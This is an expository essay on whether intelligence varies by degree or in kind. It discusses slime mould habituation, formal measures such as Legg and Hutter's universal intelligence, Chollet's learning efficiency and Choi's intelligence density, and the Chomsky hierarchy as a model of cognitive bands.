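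Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, tested whether slime moulds learn. Habituation, one of the simplest forms of learning, is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus that doesn't matter. The slime moulds had to cross a jelly bridge to reach food. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds avoid but which were harmless at the doses used. At first they crossed these bridges slowly, but after several days of repeated crossings, they crossed about as readily as slime moulds on plain bridges.

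Two results count against the possibility that the slime moulds stopped avoiding quinine or caffeine simply because they were tired or their sensors had stopped working. Those that had got used to one substance still avoided the other, and after two days without the substance they had got used to, they avoided it again. This is good evidence that a cell without neurons can change its behaviour through experience, which an ordinary thermostat can't do. The evidence for associative learning, in which an organism links one stimulus with another, is weaker. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept a critical review's finding that such experiments on single-celled organisms have had clear limitations and have not always replicated.

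The third experiment used sorting algorithms, which are procedures for putting a list in order, instead of living things. Bubble sort, for example, goes along the list and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. Usually one central program does all the swapping. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin instead treated each number as a cell that makes its own swaps by following its own copy of the algorithm. To simulate damage, they also "froze" some cells so that they would not move when they should.

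The cells still sorted themselves, and they coped better with damage than the usual versions of the algorithms. Sometimes the list became less ordered before it became more ordered, which the researchers compare to delayed gratification. When they mixed cells following different algorithms in one list, cells with the same algorithm temporarily clustered together, although no rule depended on a neighbour's algorithm.

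Nobody wrote the detours or the clusters into the rules, so both are emergent in the weak sense. Calling the detours delayed gratification is a much stronger claim. A child who leaves one sweet uneaten to get two later waits because of the later reward. In the sorting experiment, each cell swaps because of its local rule, and would do so whether or not the detour helped sort the list. The experiment shows that simple rules can tolerate damage in ways their designers didn't plan, but it gives less reason to think that the list pursues a goal.

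### Is a thermostat too easy a case?

Critics often object that definitions of this kind make thermostats intelligent. Levin and Resnik accept that thermostats are slightly intelligent and see no problem with it, because this does not credit them with anything like human thought. Levin warns against attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats. The reply is consistent, but it works only for people who already accept the definition. Those who are more confident that thermostats have no intelligence than that James was right will reject the definition.

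Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, also treats cognition as a continuum, but one that begins with living things. She describes materials that adapt to their surroundings as having only "proto-cognition", because they do not maintain themselves and nothing is good or bad for them. For the same reason, a thermostat would not count as cognitive, since it keeps the room at 20 degrees but would be no worse off at 5.

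This excludes the thermostat but ties cognition to life, and people mean different things by that. Oest, in *Life–Mind Continuity*, separates the question of which things have minds from that of what having a mind consists in. Every cognitive system could be alive even if self-maintenance were no part of what cognition is. In that case, finding that all known cognitive systems are alive would not show that a machine could never have cognition.

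### Does useful mean true?

A theory can predict well and still describe something that isn't there. Ancient astronomers predicted where the planets would be by assuming they moved on small circles carried around larger ones, but no such circles exist. So even if treating a tissue as an agent with goals is the best way to control it, the tissue might not have any goals.

Levin replies that knowing differs from "knowing" only in how much it helps to model the system as having knowledge, and that there is no further fact to get wrong. He therefore wants scientists to drop the quotation marks from phrases like "the cell 'knows'". He also says that estimates of agency depend on the observer and can change with new experiments.

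If somebody invented an easy and reliable way to steer a pigeon through its neurons, training would no longer be the most efficient way to control it. The pigeon would then move down Levin's scale without losing any of its abilities. It is more plausible to treat successful training as evidence that the pigeon can learn than as the ability itself. The evidence from slime moulds and flatworms is just as useful on that reading.

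The philosopher Fred Adams makes a related charge, that researchers on basal cognition stretch words like "learning" and "memory". He thinks real cognition needs internal states that represent things, represent them in a particular way, and can be wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms have a basic version of this. A treated worm's voltage pattern specifies two heads while its body has one, and development can go wrong when cells misread such patterns. The example shows that the pattern is more than a record of the present body. But a builder's blueprint also specifies something that doesn't exist yet, and it isn't obvious that having a blueprint amounts to thinking about anything.

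### No agreed mark of cognition

Adams's argument relies on a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that all cognitive systems meet and nothing else does. In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Facchin argues that nobody can provide one at present. It would have to pick out the right cases, show which research traditions are worth pursuing and settle which disciplines belong to cognitive science. Facchin considers two ways of finding such a mark.

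One way to look for a mark of cognition is to analyse our ordinary notion of it. Facchin argues that even if people share such a notion, analysing it would not serve the scientific purpose of a mark, since intuitions can be wrong. People once found it intuitive that the sun was a planet. The other way is to look for a scientific kind, as chemists did with strontium. But cognitive science has split into competing traditions, which treat cognition as the manipulation of symbols, as the activity of neural networks, as a self-organising process that may include the body and surroundings, or as prediction. Each has made progress by its own standards, so Facchin sees no basis for preferring one tradition's definition.

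If he is right, Adams can't exclude slime moulds by definition, nor can Levin include them that way. Chis-Ciure and Levin respond by shifting from cognition to search efficiency, which they can measure, and ask what could count as cognition if efficient search does not. But a critic can accept every measurement and still object that they have measured search efficiency rather than cognition. Levin and Resnik more modestly treat goal-directedness as a concept with typical features and no strict definition. This makes borderline cases easier to accept, but it also means that no measurement alone will show that intelligence varies continuously.

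### Cognitive organisms with uncognitive behaviour

A remaining worry is that if every organism is cognitive, the term will apply to everything living things do and so have no explanatory value. Sims replies in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that all organisms could be cognitive without all of their behaviour being cognitive. For example, people can plan holidays, but that does not make their digestion a form of thought.

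Sims treats anticipation as the minimum requirement for cognition. Some wild yeast feeds on glucose but can also use another sugar, galactose, if it first makes the necessary proteins. When glucose begins to run low, the yeast starts preparing for galactose, sometimes 3.8 hours before the glucose runs out. This uses energy now and helps the yeast only later. Sims counts it as a weak form of cognition, because the yeast's internal state is directed at a condition the yeast has not yet encountered. Only correcting a departure from a normal level, as a thermostat does, doesn't count. Organisms further along his continuum anticipate over longer periods, up to people who plan for events after their own deaths.

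His distinction resembles the one Rosenblueth and colleagues drew between feedback with and without prediction. They classed single-celled organisms as working without prediction, but Sims cites later work suggesting that bacteria anticipate falling oxygen and slime moulds anticipate regular dry spells.

If anticipation were enough, some simple machines would qualify, such as a heating timer that warms a house before its owners wake up. Sims therefore also requires the behaviour to serve the long-term survival of the whole organism. He imagines a robot that learns to swim away from water that is too hot, but might still run out of power because it never looks for energy. He excludes it because staying cool is a goal for some of its parts and not for the robot as a whole. He also excludes a moon that slows down as it approaches the farthest point of its orbit, because it has no condition to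 maintain and has learned nothing.

For Sims, cognition is a matter of degree and varies in how far into the future it extends. But a system that only reacts has no cognition, however accurately it reacts.

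## Measuring all systems on one scale

Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency measures a system on one problem at a time. Other researchers have tried to give every system a single number for its overall intelligence. Even if one of them succeeded, that wouldn't prove that intelligence is a matter of degree, because things that differ in kind can still be ranked on a continuous scale. Bicycles, cars and aeroplanes can all be ranked by top speed, but only aeroplanes can fly, and making a bicycle faster wouldn't enable it to fly.

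### Success across all environments

The best-known number of this sort comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in signals and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In chess, for example, the observation is the position on the board, and the reward might come only after a win. Their formula is

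Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where:

- π is the agent, which the formula treats purely as a rule for choosing the next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards;
- μ is an environment, and Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1;
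- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it (and has nothing to do with the *K* of search efficiency);
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity;
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Under these weights, agents that assume the simpler pattern score higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

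Suppose there were only three environments. In one, the same button out of two always pays. In another, pressing a button pays only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is chess. The agents are a chess computer that can do nothing else and a simple learner that keeps a tally of how well each button has paid. All the complexities and rewards here are invented:

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Chess computer's reward | Simple learner's reward |
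|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Switching pays | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess computer scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116, more than a hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner, because Deep Blue is useless outside chess.

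The learner cannot learn to switch buttons, because its tally doesn't record which one it pressed last. Legg and Hutter describe another agent that remembers one step further back and can learn this. If that agent earned 0.9 in the second environment, its score would be 0.141 instead of 0.116. So a capacity that the first learner could never gain through practice adds only 0.025 to the score. The score doesn't show whether an extra step of memory is a different kind of capacity or just more of what the learner already has.

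The measure also doesn't support the claim that nearly all systems have some intelligence, even though every agent scores above zero. The sum includes an environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. If we count a rock as an agent that always does nothing, it gets that reward too, but only because of how the environment is defined.

Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system, also because no general procedure finds the shortest program for everything. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, grant that turning the definition into a practical test is "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might do about as well as people, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

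### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure *K* using a chosen universal Turing machine, which they call the reference machine. Suppose we replace it with one that has chess built in. On the new machine, the one-bit program "0" describes chess, and if a program starts with "1", the machine runs the rest as the old machine would. Chess now has a complexity of 1 and a weight of 1/2. The two button games each need one more bit than before, so their weights fall to 1/16 and 1/64. The chess computer now scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.058. Their ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed and both reference machines can run the same computations.

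Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking, but expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. They pick any computable agent and give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent being tested acts exactly as the chosen agent would. After the first deviation, the environment never gives any reward again. With these weights, an agent that always does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest score when the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI. If the two machines differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

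The same method can create a gap in the scores. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward for ever or to none. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on which action it takes first. A gap in the scores therefore does not prove a difference in kind between agents.

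Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their reference machines are unnatural, but report that attempts to define a natural one to use instead have failed. Requiring that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to choose the standard machine.

The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions in a computable sequence by at most a constant. A predictor sees the next item whether or not it guessed correctly, but an acting agent may never try the action that would reveal its mistake, so a bad starting assumption can last forever.

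### Efficiency in learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account the knowledge it started with, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differed from anything it had encountered before. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on Chollet's work, explains that starting knowledge and experience must be counted because developers with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can give a system as much skill as they like, which hides how well the system itself generalises.

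Two students might both get 80 per cent in an exam, one after a week's study and the other after a year's. Their skill is the same, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent if they started with the same knowledge. An agent's universal intelligence score also depends partly on how fast it learns, since a slow learner misses early rewards, but the score isn't adjusted for what the agent knew before the test began.

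The extreme case is Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, so it could pass for a person just by looking up answers. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They count it as intelligent if it succeeds in enough environments. Blockhead is not intelligent by Chollet's definition, because it never acquires a skill.

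The choice between these definitions also affects comparisons between real systems. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles meant to require only basic knowledge that is innate or nearly innate in people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Those figures compare performance with cost rather than with experience or built-in knowledge, but they show how much an accuracy score can leave out.

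*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all we ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical worry that Chollet's test may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Even if both objections fail, his definition doesn't settle whether intelligence is a matter of degree, since learning efficiency could rise smoothly from zero or begin with a jump.

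### Choi's intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers a measure that separates Blockhead from a competent speaker without considering how either came by its abilities. A system's intelligence density is

*I* = log₂ *N* / *C*

where *N* is the number of independent outputs it can give in response to different inputs, and *C* is the number of bits needed to describe the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other. Roughly, the density measures how many different things a system can do for its size.

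A rock has at most one independent output, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so its density is 0. When a river's slope changes from 30 to 31 degrees, the change in its flow is almost entirely predictable, so Choi counts the river as having about one output, which puts its density close to 0 too. He still describes density as graded, like temperature, with every physical system having some value, however low.

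Multiplication shows what the measure is for. A table of all the products of two single digits has 100 entries. At about seven bits each, the entries take 700 bits, so the table's density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.0095. The table for two-digit numbers has 10,000 entries, and its density is about 0.0002 if each entry still takes seven bits. Choi gives 0.00005, which his own figures do not support. The method taught in schools needs only the small table and some rules for carrying, which he estimates take about 100 bits. These 800 bits are enough to multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper.

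| Digits in each number | Density of lookup table | Density of school method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0095 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.00019 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.0000028 | 0.025 |

The table has a slightly higher density for single digits, but as the numbers get longer, its density falls towards zero while the school method's rises without limit. Blockhead is also a table. For conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of about 1,300 bits each, so its density would be about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms to store it in.

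Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its description stays fixed while the number of its independent outputs grows without limit. A system whose description has to grow with each new output only memorises. He calls this distinction "not a matter of degree but of asymptotic structure", meaning it depends on what happens as the domain keeps growing. By the definition used here, it is a difference in kind, since adding entries to a table never produces a rule that covers the missing ones. A continuous scale therefore contains a break, but it can't be detected from any single score, and for single digits the system that only memorises scores higher.

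An *n*-bit adder, a circuit that adds two *n*-digit binary numbers, falls between these cases. It can receive 2²ⁿ pairs of numbers, so log₂ *N* is 2*n*, but it also needs a separate stage for each digit. If each stage took 20 bits to describe, the density would be 2*n*/20*n*, or 0.1, for any *n*. Choi concludes that the circuit computes sums correctly but does not know addition.

Choi recognises that the density is a poor guide to which of two systems is more intelligent. A single logic gate, with two independent outputs and four bits of structure, scores 0.25. He estimates that the brain's synapses hold about 10¹⁴ bits, so a person multiplying numbers would match the gate's score only once the numbers had nearly four trillion digits. Legg and Hutter object to including size in any definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we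 would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

### How solid is the break?

Choi's break depends partly on how one counts outputs. Choi counts the gate's two outputs but the adder's pairs of inputs, although different pairs often have the same sum. Counting distinct sums would roughly halve the adder's density, which would still stay roughly constant as *n* grew. Yes-or-no questions are a bigger problem. A program that can tell whether any number is prime has a fixed description but only two outputs, so by the definition it does not count as knowing which numbers are prime. If we count inputs instead, the program passes, but so does a device that always answers "no". If we count sequences of answers, a single logic gate used repeatedly would also pass.

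Some unlikely systems also count as knowing by this measure. A canyon returns a different echo for every different shout. Its description stays fixed while longer shouts produce ever more independent echoes, so it seems to know its domain as well as the school method knows multiplication. Choi leaves correctness out of the density and admits that a source of truly random outputs passes the test, so he excludes it by requiring correctness as a separate condition. That condition doesn't exclude the canyon if the task is to repeat sounds, because its echoes are then correct. Choi could accept that canyons know how to repeat sounds, but knowing would then be much more common in nature than his near-zero scores for rocks and rivers suggest.

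The level of description matters as well. Storing each weight of a neural network in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the network's density, and a brain's density depends on whether one describes its synapses or its molecules. Choi replies that physics also uses different variables at different scales, and that multiplying *C* by a constant doesn't change whether the density grows without limit. This is correct, but the adder raises a different problem. Its stages are all alike, so a short blueprint could describe one stage and give the number of copies. If the stage takes 20 bits and the number of copies takes log₂ *n* bits, the density is about 0.7 for 8 digits and 4.9 for 64, and it keeps rising. Choi treats a fixed description and an unlimited density as the same condition, but the adder's density grows without limit even though its description also grows, very slowly.

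A small redesign would take the adder across the line. Engineers can build an adder that reuses a single stage, adding one pair of digits at a time and storing the carry for the next pair. This circuit has a fixed description and can add numbers of any length, provided something else supplies the digits and records the sum. Adding more stages to the original circuit would never achieve this, because the change depends on how the parts are arranged, as it does when water freezes, and not on how many there are.

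Choi allows people the same kind of outside help. In one of his examples, a man can add only single digits, with a carry, but has a scratchpad. By repeating this one skill, he can multiply numbers of any length, and Choi says he knows multiplication. If the scratchpad doesn't count as part of the man, it is unclear why a finite adder shouldn't have one too. The best answer is that the man, unlike the adder, also decides what to write next and when to stop. But then the adder fails mainly because it cannot manage the procedure, rather than because it has a limited number of stages.

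Only one distinction survives these tests, between systems that reuse a rule for cases of any size and systems that need new parts for bigger cases. It is a difference in kind, but a one-stage adder reuses its rule just as a person does, so the distinction cannot separate intelligent systems from the rest.

### Two systems that each surpass the other

Another objection applies to every attempt to measure intelligence with a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. They argue that nobody has a principled way to list them all and weigh them against each other. Whatever score one plausible formula gives a system, an equally plausible formula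 will give it a very different one.

Suppose a crow scores 9 out of 10 for getting food out of hard-to-reach places and 0 for filling in tax returns, while a language model scores 1 and 8. The crow wins by 6.3 to 3.1 if food counts for 70 per cent of the total, but the language model wins by 5.9 to 2.7 if tax returns do. The ranking therefore depends on the weights. This goes further than Barack and Jaegle's point that a comparison needs a task, because even an agreed list of tasks would not produce a ranking without agreed weights.

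Psychologists can summarise people's abilities with a single number, IQ, because people who are good at one type of test tend to be good at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a correlation within one species need not hold elsewhere. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but this does not show that they have the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people. Even for people, an overall score may leave out a great deal. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious how much weight it should get relative to solving verbal puzzles.

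Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against ranking all systems on one scale has some mathematical support. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any agent and any supposedly superior rival, they can construct an environment that rewards the agent and punishes the rival. But the result holds even for an agent that always does nothing, so it shows only that comparisons need a narrower set of tasks. Within such a set, some systems rank above others however the tasks are weighted. For example, a laptop can do any sum that a pocket calculator can, and more, so it ranks higher on any weighting of those tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. Their argument rules out a complete ranking of all systems but allows many partial ones.

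They also say that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general", and call general intelligence a matter of degree in a huge number of dimensions. Having many dimensions doesn't rule out a sharp break, because any one of them could contain one. They mention that people cannot detect electric fields in water, as some fish can. Sharper eyesight would not give us that ability, so this is a difference in kind, but it is a difference in perception and not obviously in intelligence.

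Systems can differ along many dimensions without differing in kind. One car may be faster and another roomier, so each surpasses the other in one respect, but they still differ only in degree.

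## The Chomsky hierarchy as a model of differences in kind

Choi's contrast between a rule that covers cases of any size and a table that needs a new entry for each case resembles an older and more exact distinction between formal languages. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted these languages into four nested classes, each of which needs a different type of abstract machine. Mathematicians have proved that machines of one type can do things that no machine of a simpler type can do, however large. People who think that intelligence comes in a few bands, or ranges of systems that differ from one another by degree but from systems outside the range in kind, can therefore use the hierarchy as a model.

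### Formal languages and grammars

In this theory, an alphabet is any finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. For example, ab, bba and aaaa are strings over the alphabet {a, b}. A formal language is any set of strings. It can be finite, such as {ab, ba}, or infinite, such as the set of all strings without b. This definition does not involve meaning. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, point out that a grammar can accept "cat" and reject "katze" without containing any information about cats.

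Nobody can list an infinite language, but a finite set of rules, called a grammar, can specify one. The usual type of grammar starts with a placeholder, S, and has rules for replacing one piece of a string with another until no placeholders remain. Here is a grammar with two rules:

- S → aSb
- S → ab

Using the first rule twice and then the second gives S, aSb, aaSbb and finally aaabbb. The grammar produces every string of one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, a language that theorists write as aⁿbⁿ. English has a similar pattern. "The mouse died" has one noun and one verb. "The mouse the cat chased died" has two nouns followed by two verbs. "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased died" has three of each, although few people can follow it.

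### Four classes and four machines

Chomsky obtained the classes by putting stricter and stricter limits on the rules. Hunter (2020), in *The Chomsky Hierarchy*, sets out the limits, which in words are roughly these:

| Class | What a rule may do | Machine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Replace a placeholder with one letter, or with one letter and one placeholder | Finite automaton | Any number of a's |
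| Context-free | Replace a placeholder with any non-empty string | Pushdown automaton | aⁿbⁿ |
| Context-sensitive | As above, but the rule may apply only between particular neighbours | Linear-bounded automaton | aⁿbⁿcⁿ |
| Unrestricted | Replace any non-empty string with any string | Turing machine | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually halt |

Each class in the table contains the one above it, plus some languages that need its looser rules. A language belongs to a class if at least one grammar of that class produces it, so producing a language with a powerful grammar doesn't show that the language needs one. Hunter gives an unrestricted grammar for strings of a's whose length is a power of two, but a context-sensitive grammar can produce the same strings.

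A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads a string one letter at a time, and its current state and the letter it reads determine which state it enters next. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state its designer has marked as accepting. It recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and no others. A thermostat is roughly a finite automaton with two states, heating on and heating off.

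An automaton with three states can recognise any number of a's followed by any number of b's without counting them. The automaton starts in state 1 and stays there while it reads a's. The first b moves it to state 2, where it stays while it reads b's. If it then reads an a, it moves to state 3 and can never leave. States 1 and 2 are accepting, so the automaton accepts aab but rejects aba.

Besides states, a pushdown automaton has a stack, a memory in which only the top item is available. Fitch and Friederici compare it to a stack of trays in a cafeteria. To recognise aⁿbⁿ, the automaton adds a tray for each a and removes one for each b, then checks that the trays run out exactly when the string does. A stack suits nested patterns because the last item in is the first out. In the sentence about the mouse, the last noun, "dog", goes with the first verb, "bit". But a pushdown automaton can't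 recognise the set of all strings whose second half repeats the first in the same order, such as abbabb, because the stack returns the first half backwards. Stabler (2012), in *Patterns and factors in natural systems*, gives a context-sensitive grammar for these strings.

A linear-bounded automaton can read and write anywhere on a tape that is only as long as its input string. It can recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ by crossing off one a, one b and one c on each pass and checking that all three run out together. A single stack would be empty after matching the a's with the b's, leaving nothing to compare the c's with.

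A Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape, can recognise descriptions of machines that halt by running each machine and accepting if it stops. No linear-bounded automaton can recognise all and only these descriptions. Such an automaton has only finitely many configurations for any given string, so one can always work out whether it will accept, whereas Turing proved that no general procedure can work out whether a machine will halt.

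### Why no finite automaton recognises aⁿbⁿ

Suppose somebody claims to have a finite automaton that recognises aⁿbⁿ. It has some number of states, *k*.

1. Give it one a, then start again and give it two, and so on up to *k* + 1. Note which state it is in after each string.
2. There are *k* + 1 strings but only *k* states, so at least two different numbers of a's, *i* and *j*, must leave it in the same state.
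3. Add *i* b's to both strings. The automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the next letter, so it again finishes in the same state both times.
4. It must accept the first string, which has *i* a's and *i* b's. It therefore also accepts the second, which has *j* a's and *i* b's and is not in the language.

An automaton with three states, for example, can't reach a different state for each of the strings a, aa, aaa and aaaa. If a and aaaa lead to the same state, an automaton that accepts ab will also accept aaaab. A fourth state could keep a and aaaa apart, but with five such strings, at least two would again have to share a state. Hunter explains that any two beginnings that lead to the same state are interchangeable from then on, because the automaton keeps no record of how they differed.

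The language aⁿbⁿ therefore provides a separating task, one that every system in a higher band could do, given resources, and that no system in a lower band could do at any size. A pushdown automaton with rules for another language could do the task, but it would fail until somebody changed its rules. Fitch and Friederici call anything above the finite-state level "supra-regular", which includes aⁿbⁿ.

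### The finite-memory objection

The proof works only if *n* has no limit. If *n* never exceeds 1,000, an automaton with 2,002 states can recognize the strings. It needs 1,001 states to record how many a's it has read, from 0 to 1,000, another 1,000 to record how many b's should still follow after the first b, and one for strings that have already broken the pattern.

Every physical system, including a brain, has finite memory. A laptop with 8 gigabytes has about 64 billion bits, so its memory can be in 2 to the power of 64 billion different states, which is a finite number. Stabler quotes a standard textbook's remark that a computer "can be viewed as a finite state system". Strictly speaking, the thermostat, the crow, the person and the laptop all belong in the lowest class and differ only in how many states they have, as we would expect if the gradation claim were true. The argument for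 bands therefore seems to depend on infinite memory, which no real system has.

Defenders of the hierarchy reply that a mechanism differs from the memory it happens to have. For example, a device with eleven bits of memory could use ten to store a number from 0 to 1,023 and the eleventh to record whether the b's have started. The device adds one for each a and subtracts one for each b, so it can check aⁿbⁿ for any *n* up to 1,023. One could also describe it as a finite automaton with 2,048 states and a table of 4,096 entries that gives the next state for each state and letter.

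Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different predictions about adding memory. If an engineer adds one bit to the counter, the limit rises to 2,047 and the rule stays the same. A device that actually stored the table would behave identically to the counter before the change, but it would gain nothing from extra memory until somebody filled in another 4,096 entries. Chalmers made a similar point about rocks, arguing that what a system computes depends partly on what it would do in other circumstances.

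Stabler applies this reasoning to language. He treats a speaker's grammar, memory limits and lifespan as three separate factors. He compares the claim that people have a supra-regular grammar with the everyday claim that a computer can parse arithmetic expressions. We accept the claim about computers even though any computer will run out of memory if the expression is long enough.

Fitch and Friederici add that people make the mistakes expected of a pushdown automaton with a shallow stack. Such an automaton can connect two words that are far apart, but has trouble with several nested clauses. In one of their examples, fifteen words separate "woman" from "seems", and an attentive reader would still notice if the verb were "seem". The sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog is much harder, though it is only nine words long. This pattern fits a shallow stack, but also a finite automaton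 with one state for "singular subject", another for "plural subject" and too few states for deep nesting.

Fitch and Friederici also report an argument by the psycholinguist Willem Levelt that children could not learn a finite-state model of English. To connect "woman" with "seems", a model that predicts each word from the previous fifteen would need about 4¹⁵ parameters, or more than a billion. Fitch and Friederici say a child would have to learn about 30 a second throughout childhood, although a billion spread over ten years is closer to three a second. Stabler replies that the number need not be so large unless each parameter is independent of the others. The argument also applies only to models that remember a fixed number of recent words. A finite automaton could instead use one of its states to remember that the subject is singular, for as long as necessary.

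Stabler has a better argument, based on sentences like "the claim that the claim is funny is funny", where the clause in the middle has the same structure as the sentence "the claim is funny". If people use the same rule for both, they can apply it to its own results, and the rule sets no limit on the number of levels. A finite automaton would need a separate copy of the clause for each level of nesting. Stabler considers this much stronger evidence than people's judgements about deeply nested sentences, which would also fit a fuzzy limit of two or three levels.

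The reply answers the objection, but it turns a claim about bands into a claim about how a system is organised, not only about what it does. Two systems could give the same answer to every string that either will ever encounter and still belong to different bands. Legg and Hutter, who judge agents only by their success, would have no reason to rank one above the other.

### Balari and Lorenzo's computational phenotypes

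The linguists Balari and Lorenzo (2009), in *Pere Alberch's Developmental Morphospaces and the Evolution of Cognition*, turn the hierarchy into a theory of how minds evolve. They start from the biologist Pere Alberch's work on how bodies develop. Alberch studied, among other things, the number of digits on a limb, which is always a whole number even though the processes that shape an embryo can vary continuously. He argued that development allows only a limited set of forms. A change in growth often makes no important difference, but near a boundary between two forms, a very small change can produce the other one.

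Balari and Lorenzo propose that minds also come in a limited set of forms, which they call computational phenotypes. They describe at least four. CP3 has the power of a finite automaton, CP2 of a pushdown automaton, CP1 of a linear-bounded automaton and CP0 of a Turing machine. They say "at least" because theorists have since added further classes. Jäger and Rogers (2012), in *Formal language theory*, review finer divisions, some of them within the regular languages. *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (2025) uses such divisions alongside the original hierarchy to set graded problems for artificial neural networks. Adding classes would increase the number of distinct kinds, but would not make the differences between them continuous.

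According to Balari and Lorenzo, the levels differ only in memory. They conclude that evolution did not have to redesign the brain's basic way of computing, because "larger and more sophisticated systems of memory" could produce the more powerful phenotypes. But a larger memory is not necessarily a more sophisticated one. Adding states to a finite automaton makes its memory larger, but it still can't recognise aⁿbⁿ. To do that, it needs a more sophisticated memory, such as a stack.

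Balari and Lorenzo place human language in the lower part of CP1, just above the context-free level. Most researchers in the field agree, according to Fitch and Friederici. Balari and Lorenzo place birdsong typically at CP3 and never above CP2. They think that birdsong and language both depend on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, for sequencing, but that language has more working memory available from the cortex.

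Weaver birds may need something like CP1 to tie the knots in their nests, because a bird has to keep one part of the knot in memory until a later movement completes it. Balari and Lorenzo therefore distinguish CP1 from language, which also needs symbols. An animal could have the required memory but use it only for movements or melodies.

They leave CP0 out of the range of possible minds because they assume that natural limits on development make the probability of reaching it zero. But natural limits also rule out the machine for CP1, which needs a memory that grows with the length of the sentence. If we ignore such limits when we place language at CP1, we can't use them to exclude CP0. And a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the rules of any Turing machine. Excluding CP0 makes more sense for the unaided language system, since linguists have found that unrestricted grammars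 are more powerful than human languages need.

Their theory also explains how gradual evolution could produce a difference in kind. In *Computational Phenotypes*, Balari and Lorenzo (2009) say that no system is partway between a finite-state system and a context-free one, but that development can change gradually until it reaches a critical point, where the next small change causes a jump. They cite research on brain growth to show that small changes in timing can have large effects. In humans, a stage of cell division that produces neurons begins only a few days later than in monkeys, but the delay gives the precursor cells longer to multiply. Humans end up with an estimated eight to sixteen times as many neurons, which three or four extra doublings would explain.

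Having more neurons is still a difference in quantity. The extra neurons would move a brain into a higher band only if they also formed a new type of memory. Brain growth could have supplied the material for such a memory, but it doesn't show that evolution built one.

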